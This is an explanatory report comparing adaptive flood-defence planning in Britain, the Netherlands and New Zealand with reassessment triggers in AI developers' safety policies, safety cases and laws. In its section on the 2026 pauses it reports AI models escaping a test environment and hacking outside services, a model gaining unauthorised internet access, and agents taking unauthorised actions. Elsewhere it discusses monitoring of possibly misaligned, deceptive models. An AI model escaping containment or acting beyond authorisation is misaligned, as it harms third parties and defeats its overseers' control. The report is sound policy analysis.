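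The government approved the plan with a budget of 350 million pounds for the first ten years. Planners also earmarked land for future defences, despite pressure to build on it. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow and erosion. It reviews the monitoring results every five years and reassesses the whole plan every ten. In the first five-year review, the agency found it hard to separate trends from natural variation. The same difficulty makes peak river flows a very slow signpost in the Netherlands.

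As a result of the ten-year review, the Environment Agency in 2023 moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. This gives the boroughs and landowners along the river 15 years less to raise their walls, a large change for a plan that was only 11 years old. The agency had set a date for reassessing the plan, so it would have done so even if no indicator had given a clear signal. The Thames experience is therefore better evidence for scheduled reviews informed by monitoring than for trigger values.

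### How many plans include monitoring

The Dutch and British plans are unusual. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, found 1,442 papers that cited any of three founding works on pathways. They narrowed these down by keyword and by reading, added a few others, and studied 238 in depth. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved the people concerned.

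Only 18 of the 238 papers identified indicators to monitor, and 13 defined values that would trigger further action. Most of those 13 used the values in a computer model to generate pathways, not to alert a real authority. Researchers evidently find it easier to lay out a sequence of future policies than to specify what would prompt a move from one to the next. Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that planners still lack methods for deciding what to monitor and for turning the data into signals.

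A count of academic papers is an imperfect guide to what governments do, because some authorities monitor without publishing research about it, and a paper on another aspect of pathways may not need to mention triggers. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Haasnoot and colleagues cite a study of coastal planning that found something like a pathways approach in only 8 of 61 regions, mostly rich ones. They give the Thames plan, the Delta Programme and New York as examples of monitoring in practice.

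They also report that authorities have fully carried out few pathways anywhere. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody could have completed a pathway to 2100 by 2024. It would be fairer to ask whether authorities took the first steps and made later decisions on time. Even so, Haasnoot and colleagues give three reasons for slow progress that have nothing to do with the length of the plans:

- Most planning rules are static. A zoning plan, for instance, normally says what people may build on a site and has no provision for withdrawing permission when the sea reaches a certain level.
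- Decision-makers don't want to make conditions uncertain for developers.
- Developers want quick profits, and the politicians who grant permission face elections long before the consequences appear.

The law allows American agencies to write adaptive plans for water management, but courts have rejected some because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal obligations. A judge has good reason to object if an agency promises only to monitor the situation and respond appropriately, since nobody could show that it had broken the promise. An agency with a stated objective, a trigger value and a prepared response would be in a stronger position, but it would have to do the work that most of the 238 papers left out.

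### New Zealand

New Zealand has put pathways into its national guidance on coastal planning, including advice on designing early warnings, triggers and thresholds. Local authorities have used pathways to plan for coasts and rivers. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*, a 2025 review of a decade of practice there, reports that researchers and planners have improved monitoring systems and developed ways to stage managed retreat, in which people gradually move out of places that have become too dangerous. It also describes games that help decision-makers get used to uncertainty. The review is cautious overall because people know a good deal about the likely effects of climate change but have taken little concrete action in advance.

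The case of the Hutt River, near Wellington, shows why residents may dislike waiting for a trigger. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, planners there could have spread the decisions over time, but residents asked for early managed retreat to make room for the river. Money was available then and might not have been later, and residents also thought it fairer to spare the people affected years of uncertainty. A pathways map shows the option to move the houses as open until its decision point, but the option may be lost sooner if the funding runs out. While they wait, owners have to live in houses they may find hard to sell.

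In another New Zealand case, participants looked at a neighbourhood where rainwater drains away by gravity. When they saw the limits of the drainage system, they worked out a series of larger changes, including retreat, that they might not otherwise have considered. The exercise suggests that pathways can widen a discussion, but it was exploratory and didn't test whether anyone would carry out the resulting plan.

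### When people disagree about the objective

The most fundamental criticism came early. *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change* (Wise, Fazey and colleagues, 2014) argues that pathways suit situations with a clear decision-maker and an undisputed goal. It treats the Thames Barrier as such a case because the barrier belongs to a fairly closed system with technical solutions. But on many coasts, several authorities share power and residents disagree about what to protect.

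One example is Australia's coastal councils, which have to choose whether to protect private property and ecosystems or accept their loss. The councils are short of money and staff, and state policies are unclear about who is responsible and who should pay compensation. A few had acted through planning rules, mostly to limit their legal liability and protect public assets. Better estimates of sea-level rise would not have settled what the councils were supposed to achieve.

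Haasnoot and colleagues reply that planners can start by putting measures in order and leave the thresholds vague. Planners can also ask residents to help choose the triggers, or test how much the result depends on people's values. In Lakes Entrance, a small town in southeastern Australia, planners built local pathways around changes that would affect people's lives, and the researchers involved found that this helped build agreement.

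In Dutch fresh water policy, the authorities could agree on many early measures, but because the thresholds were left vague, they couldn't say when the next ones would be due. Starting with vague thresholds may still be the only way to get a plan adopted, but it works best if the plan also sets a date by which somebody must define the objective.

### Whether small steps prevent large ones

Wise and colleagues also object that pathways favour gradual adjustments over deeper changes in how people live and govern. They cite a survey of 558 articles on adaptation, in which 70% treated the climate as the main source of vulnerability and only 3% focused on the social causes of vulnerability. Pathways studies made up only part of this literature, so the figures are evidence of a general habit in adaptation research more than of a fault in the pathways method.

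Practitioners have seen the same tendency. In theory, planners can arrange measures in any order, but Bloemen and colleagues observe that they usually put small measures first, larger ones next and drastic ones last. Each round of dike strengthening adds to lock-in, so a drastic measure can remain on the pathways map for decades while becoming less attractive. Authorities often carry out such measures only after a disaster. New York's planners had expected to adapt gradually and saw a need for deeper change across the region only after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

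Defenders answer that the method can expose the limits of gradual change if planners test it hard enough. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend looking beyond 2100 and including unlikely but severe scenarios. Planners can also start from a desirable future and work backwards to the decisions it requires. A pathways study of part of Miami found that engineering works could only delay the city's need to change how it used the land. Bloemen and colleagues suggest that authorities could write off medium-term investments over a shorter period, which would make authorities less reluctant to replace them.

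The Dutch review of 2026 gives both sides some support. After the Delta Programme began, the authorities spent 16 years strengthening the existing system before concluding that the present course could not continue. But they reached that conclusion without first suffering a catastrophic flood. According to Deltaprogramma, the Dutch will have to accept that some areas become salty and that farming must change in some places. The government has yet to show that it will impose such changes on the people affected.

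### The cost of keeping options open

Some officials prefer a fixed plan even when they understand the uncertainty. In one case that Haasnoot and colleagues describe, planners who used a simplified pathways method better understood how uncertain future sea levels were, but then used this uncertainty to justify a static solution. They had little experience with adaptive plans, saw legal obstacles, and were unwilling to prescribe actions that their successors might find difficult to enforce.

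There is some evidence that a fixed rule can work better in practice than guidance that changes with the science. Bloemen and colleagues cite a British comparison of official guidance for rivers and coasts. River planners had to allow for a 20% increase in peak flows, which experts regarded as a makeshift estimate at best. Coastal planners received guidance that was updated to follow the latest science. The river rule was quite effective in changing local plans, while the coastal guidance made organisations more anxious about whether and how to adapt. A designer can build a wall to a crude number, but may postpone it if a better number is expected soon.

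An undecided plan also affects people outside government. If the Dutch government hasn't decided whether to supply more fresh water, farmers may hesitate to expand in ways that need it. Bloemen and colleagues think this hesitation can be useful because it keeps farmers from becoming more dependent on a supply that may fail. But if the government ruled out the extra water, more farmers might invest in salt-tolerant crops. Planners should therefore consider what other people will do while they wait for a decision, as well as the disadvantages of deciding too early.

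Defenders of pathways accept that a plan needs institutions to support it. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend long-term funding, clear responsibilities, and laws that keep the plan going after the people who wrote it have left, and they cite the Delta Programme as an example. A law can require future ministers to review the evidence and respond publicly while leaving the decision to them. The Dutch arrangement does roughly this and has survived several changes of government. But a minister can still respond by asking for more research, and only a stated decision point would show when there is no longer time for it.

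## 2023–2026: reassessment triggers in AI safety policies, safety cases and law

AI developers have tried to specify in advance what they must do if a warning sign appears, unlike the Dutch with their warning about Antarctic ice. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a set of rules linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI published similar rules in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

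Holden Karnofsky generalized the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, delaying development or release until they are ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and the commitment places little burden on developers until then. Adaptation tipping points appeal to flood planners for much the same reason.

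Dutch planners monitor the outside world, whereas most if-then commitments concern how capable a model can become before its safeguards are inadequate, and do not account for changes in the rest of the world.

The commitments spread quickly. In May 2024, leading developers agreed in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which describes the agreement, also cites a 2025 count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nine of the twelve published policies METR counted contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development.

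### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) eight times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy's changelog shows that the company has both tightened and loosened its rules.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, having found that the shorter interval made teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer and stopped specifying the tests in advance. These changes gave developers of new tests more flexibility but removed a fixed number, the buffer, that outsiders could have checked.

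In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, and applied stronger protections, although it wasn't certain that the model was that capable. But that month it also narrowed the security standard for such models by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees contributed little to these dangers.

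The largest loosening of Anthropic's safety policy came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it, and none would pause if they all acted on it.

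Version 3.0 also introduced a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it considers those dangers justified. Later revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic has also redefined a threshold that its models arguably met. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that, on a literal reading, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel chemical or biological weapons. It considered that reading a poor match for the danger it had in mind. In May it changed the threshold to a model that can replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic changed a definition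 that would have required it to act. It publishes marked-up comparisons of its versions, so outsiders can see the change.

### Recognising a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has reached a trigger. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and continuing the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

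Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year on a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, so at double the rate they would improve 81-fold.

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one, a difference probably too small for anyone to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned the other way. Ajeya Cotra,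 a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Anthropic had revised this threshold too, a week before the date METR examined. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if overall progress speeds up. If AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because overall progress might continue on its existing trend.

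On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy covers expected as well as observed doubling, with good reason, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

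A forecast gives an earlier signal but is harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Zinner points out that the withheld material included forecasts for future models.

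When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. If a risk report covers a model past this threshold and omits information that matters to the overall risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version. But Anthropic doesn't have to stop developing more capable models, except in two situations that depend on its competitors.

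### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. An internal safety group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that a committee of the board can also delay a release. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has acted without definitive evidence that a model had reached a level, treating GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risks in 2025.

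The 2025 revision also simplified the earlier framework's four levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

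Google DeepMind tests its models for critical capability levels, using an alert threshold set low enough to flag when a model may reach one before the next round of tests. This resembles the margin that planners leave between a decision point and a tipping point. When a model reaches a critical level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and extended the reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

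### When a competitor moves first

A developer that delays a model may lose customers to competitors. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI therefore reserved the right, in its 2025 revision, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

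Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such a clause is conditional and public, as a good trigger should be, but relaxes a commitment instead of improving protection.

The case for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the danger one developer adds to what already exists. If attackers can use a competitor's unprotected system, a second developer's safeguards prevent less harm. But the total danger has risen, and attackers might use the competitor's system to get past the second developer's safeguards. So a competitor's release is a reason to re-examine a safety case, which could lead to stronger safeguards instead of weaker ones.

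Anthropic's current policy promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches their level of protection. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but would decide at the time.

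### How thresholds differ between developers

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers differ in their risk levels, how often they test, how much margin they leave and what they promise to do. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of three policies in detail and tried to convert it into common units.

They found the greatest differences in cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Versions before 3.0 described the danger but put off choosing one. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold only if it helps enough with serious attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

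As a common unit for misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose expected yearly harm, which they calculate for each kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm that AI adds can be estimated by subtracting the harm expected without it from the harm expected with it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs 500,000 dollars. The expected harm is 10 million dollars. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to 18 million, so the model adds 8 million. If the number of criminals then doubles for unrelated reasons and the model has the same proportional effect, it adds 16 million. A developer with a limit of 10 million dollars of added harm would have crossed it without changing the model.

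The calculation also includes a multiplier for access, because a model that only staff can use poses less danger than a public one. Anterola and colleagues estimated that the most advanced models of June 2026 would cause an additional $68 billion of cyber harm a year under public access. They compared this with a reference value of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in Californian law. Only internal use fell clearly below that value, though access for vetted customers might also do so if outside audits confirmed that the safeguards worked.

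These figures are illustrations. They rest on an estimate of present cybercrime that ranges from 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year, the researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, and the Californian figure concerns a single incident. The researchers also ignored how AI helps defenders. Even if defensive AI cancelled out the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, about 18 billion dollars would remain. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to propose a number. For automated research, they proposed a threshold based on the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic also uses.

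Developers also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a baseline without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a model's assessed risk doesn't fall just because competitors release similar models. Under Meta's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model is less likely to meet that test once others offer the same help, even though the danger to the public may have grown.

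### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to identify which claim in a safety case has stopped being true. A capability threshold can signal that a developer should strengthen its safeguards, but it doesn't identify the failed claim. The proposed method uses safety performance indicators, borrowed from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars that recommends them. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim, and the claim no longer holds if the measurement passes a set limit.

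Cârlan and colleagues combined these indicators with safety cases that software can partly check. The software tracks which claims depend on which evidence, so it can find everything that a failed claim supported. For the earlier argument about an AI assistant and cyberattacks, the process might run as follows.

1. The developer attaches an indicator to the external premise that attackers have no better tools than its testers. The indicator is the time needed to get past the safeguards with the best program for sale, and the limit is one week.
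2. Investigators find a program that does it in an afternoon.
3. The software marks the premise as unsupported, along with the inference and the conclusion that depend on it. The original test results keep their status.
4. A named person has to decide whether to restrict the assistant, find other evidence for the conclusion or withdraw the system.

This would be a reassessment trigger similar to a signpost in Assumption-Based Planning, except that software traces the consequences through the argument. The software can't judge whether the argument was sound, which Cârlan and colleagues regard as the most important question, especially for severe risks. They demonstrated the method on a template for a cyber safety case, not on a deployed model, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would produce in practice.

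Later work has moved some way in this direction. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps testing the model after release and uses the results to update an estimate of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A developer could attach an indicator to each of these claims and doubts.

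Between scheduled reports, Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If attackers gain a new tool, neither condition is met, so the policy doesn't require a new analysis. Anthropic does continually assess ways around its safeguards, using bug bounties and threat intelligence. But like the Dutch Signal Group, it has not published a threshold at which anyone must act on the findings.

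### Legal duties to update

European rules come closer to requiring such conditions. Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

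A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five kinds of example:

- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed, for instance through further training or access to new tools.
- People use the model differently, or build it into different systems.
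- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have cast doubt on the tests or on the risk assessment as a whole.

For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must assess its general safety framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

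The list of conditions goes well beyond the unspecified "new facts" in the EU's 2012 directive on dangerous substances. A developer that wrote "attackers can buy a program that gets past the safeguards in less than a week" would turn an external premise into a legal trigger. But the developer writes the list, and the Code doesn't require a signpost or trigger value for each condition. A vague entry such as "a significant change in attackers' abilities" would postpone the argument about what counts as significant until after the change. The developer also only has to finish the update within a reasonable time.

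California's law SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI frontier governance framework compliance era*. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a new report whenever they release or substantially modify a model.

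The law requires the framework to describe how the developer will update it, including any criteria that trigger an update, but doesn't specify those criteria. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to update the document as its processes and legal requirements change. That promise alone would not oblige OpenAI to respond to a change in what attackers can do.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. However, the law doesn't require them to revise their safety frameworks after an incident, so a framework could stay unchanged until its yearly review.

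### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold. OpenAI assessed individual tasks before letting them resume, and kept many paused until it could move them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

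OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. They were the incident and preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework required a halt at that level until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, so a condition set in advance probably contributed to the pause. But OpenAI had not determined that Astra was Critical, and it acted only after an accident had exposed the weakness of its test environment. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough.

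OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). This pause is easier to classify because the company decided to stop after the breach, when it judged the breach serious enough.

OpenAI afterwards turned some of that judgement into rules. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so most of any delay would come from noticing a problem and deciding to give the order. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Because these reviews are tied to a model's stage of deployment, they would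 not by themselves reopen a safety case if the outside world changed after release.

Also responding to an event, Anthropic paused some training and evaluations around the beginning of September after it found that its agents had taken unauthorised actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

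The November pause came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. The declaration may have influenced the decision, but meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause, so pausing was a judgement call rather than an automatic response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. He argues for slowing development enough to make it safe, and considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

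The pauses are evidence that developers sometimes stop despite competition. But three of the four followed an incident, much as changes in Dutch flood policy used to follow floods. Waiting for an incident before pausing works only if the first one is small enough to recover from.

### The triggers compared

The table sorts the main triggers by what they monitor and where the condition lies. The last row is a research proposal.

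| Trigger | What it monitors | Threshold | Required action | Who decides | Model or outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help given to people with basic technical training | Significant help towards potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Maintain strong protections against misuse and theft | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Model |
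| Anthropic, novel weapons | Ability to replace scarce experts | A well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | Extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Model |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Reliance on AI, its access and its capacity for deception | Sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe becomes plausible | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Model and its use |
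| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace researchers, and the pace of AI progress | Full replacement, or double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | Security, record-keeping and testing, with outside review of heavily redacted reports | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Model and company research |
| Anthropic, early update | Capabilities and risks of a new model | Significantly greater than those already analysed | Publish an analysis, within 30 days for internal models | Anthropic | Model |
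| Anthropic, competitors | Competitors' models and safeguards | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at all relevant competitors | Delay until it meets the relevant safety standard | Anthropic | Outside world, once a model passes the research threshold |
| OpenAI, High | Dangerous capabilities | For example, automating attacks on reasonably defended targets | Safeguards before release | Leadership, with board oversight | Model |
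| OpenAI, Critical | Dangerous capabilities | For example, exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Halt development until it has specified safeguards | Leadership, with board oversight | Model |
| OpenAI, competitors | Competitors' releases | A high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None, but OpenAI may relax its requirements | OpenAI | Outside world |
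| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Help with serious attacks | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Approve a safety case before release | Internal governance body | Model and its effect on outside harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Grounds for considering the risks acceptable | A listed condition occurs, or something else materially undermines the grounds | Update the model report | Developer, supervised by the AI Office | Either |
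| SB 53, framework | Criteria the developer publishes | The developer's choice, with a review at least yearly | Review the framework and update it as appropriate | Developer | Either |
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | One occurs | Report to the state within 15 days | Developer | Model and its effects |
| Dynamic safety case | An indicator for each chosen claim | A limit set in advance | Re-examine the claim and whatever depends on it | Developer | Either |

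Most of the developers' own triggers concern the model. Those that depend directly on the outside world are based on monitoring competitors, and they lead the developer to change how much safety it has promised, not to check whether its safety argument still holds. Mengesha similarly criticises the policies for lacking external signposts. The European Code and dynamic safety cases can cover external premises, but only if someone identifies the right conditions beforehand.

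In nearly every row, the developer also decides whether the condition has occurred. METR could dispute how Anthropic interpreted its own research threshold because Anthropic had given METR access to confidential data. Anthropic also had the right to decide how much of that data METR could publish.

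## 2022–2026: proposals to use these methods for AI, and whether AI meets their conditions

Since 2022 several writers have suggested that people who govern AI could learn from flood planners and others who plan under deep uncertainty. They have mostly borrowed the general principle that policies should adapt, or the practice of testing a policy against many possible futures. None of the main proposals calculates an adaptation tipping point for an AI policy or arranges AI policies into pathways with decision points.

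### What the proposals borrow

The earliest proposal came from online forums about catastrophic risks. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, which began as a talk in 2022, introduced the methods, and *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) sketched how researchers might apply them to AI. The researchers would first build an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules. An algorithm would then search for combinations of policies, such as transparency rules and funding for safety research, where no other combination does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Finally, the researchers would test these combinations in tens of thousands of scenarios and keep those that perform acceptably in most of them.

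This is close to robust decision making. *Rebooting AI Governance* outlines two examples, fairness and the risk that AI destroys humanity, but describes them as very rough and includes no working model. Such a model would need rules for how developers respond to regulation, and experts disagree about how they do. If the rules are wrong, every scenario used to test a policy will contain the same error. Dutch planners also depend on models, but they can check them against decades of river and sea level records.

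Readers of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* argued about whether deep uncertainty requires special methods. One described an action that might lead to a great outcome worth 1,000 points, a good one worth 500, or a bad one worth minus 500. With no way to learn more, this reader would treat the three as equally likely and act, because the average is 333 points. But the average depends on how people count the outcomes. If they count three routes to the bad outcome as separate possibilities, the average falls to zero. Another reader pointed out that every added scenario changes all the weights, and suggested looking for actions that would be right whatever people learn later, and for information that would change the other decisions. The result would be a sequence of decisions much like a pathway, though the comment was about decisions in general, not AI.

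Other writers borrowed from environmental policy the idea of revising rules as evidence arrives. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence policy issues for Aotearoa New Zealand* recommends adaptive policymaking in general terms. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) is more specific and discusses the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Reuel and Undheim warn that developers may train models to just below the threshold, and that better algorithms may make the number obsolete. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model exactly at the threshold could be matched three years later with an eighth of the computation. They suggest that the law could have specified criteria for revisiting its definition of systemic risk, which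 would have served as a reassessment trigger for the law itself.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examined how four American, Chinese and European frameworks provide for change. None specified what information would lead to a revision. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily regard this as a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every development and an official with discretion can respond to a surprise. They also want officials to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests, when a danger could spread quickly. If damage doubles every month, a three-month delay multiplies it by eight, while three months of extra safeguards cost only three times as much as one month.

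Officials could keep most of that discretion even with a fixed trigger. For example, a law could require a regulator to reconsider the computing threshold once a model trained with a tenth of that much computation passes a certain test, but let the regulator decide what to do next.

In a March 2026 paper, Mengesha draws most directly on the flood planners and cites their work on pathways. Mengesha acknowledges that developers' policies contain clear internal triggers, but finds no external signposts or prepared pathways for dangers that cross from one field to another, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. To prepare for such cases, Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan giving the threshold at which they would act,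 what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

A basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Mengesha also suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing, and warns that organisations may file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Most of these plans would apply after prevention had failed. The registry is therefore closer to a flood evacuation plan than to an adaptive pathway, which replaces a policy before it fails.

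### A pilot study of government preparedness

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues examined what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They object to preparing mainly for the risks that seem most likely. Britain's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. They instead look for abilities that would help in many different crises, an approach borrowed from robust decision making.

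They considered four kinds of danger: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid near-identical scenarios. The full design pairs each of 28 scenarios with each of 65 government capabilities, for a total of 1,820 pairs. For each pair, a rater judges whether the capability would help, whether a government could use it at short notice, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

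The team's own members did the ratings, and they had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. All but one of the 13 seemed to require preparation before a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government that lacked any of those 12 might be unable to respond.

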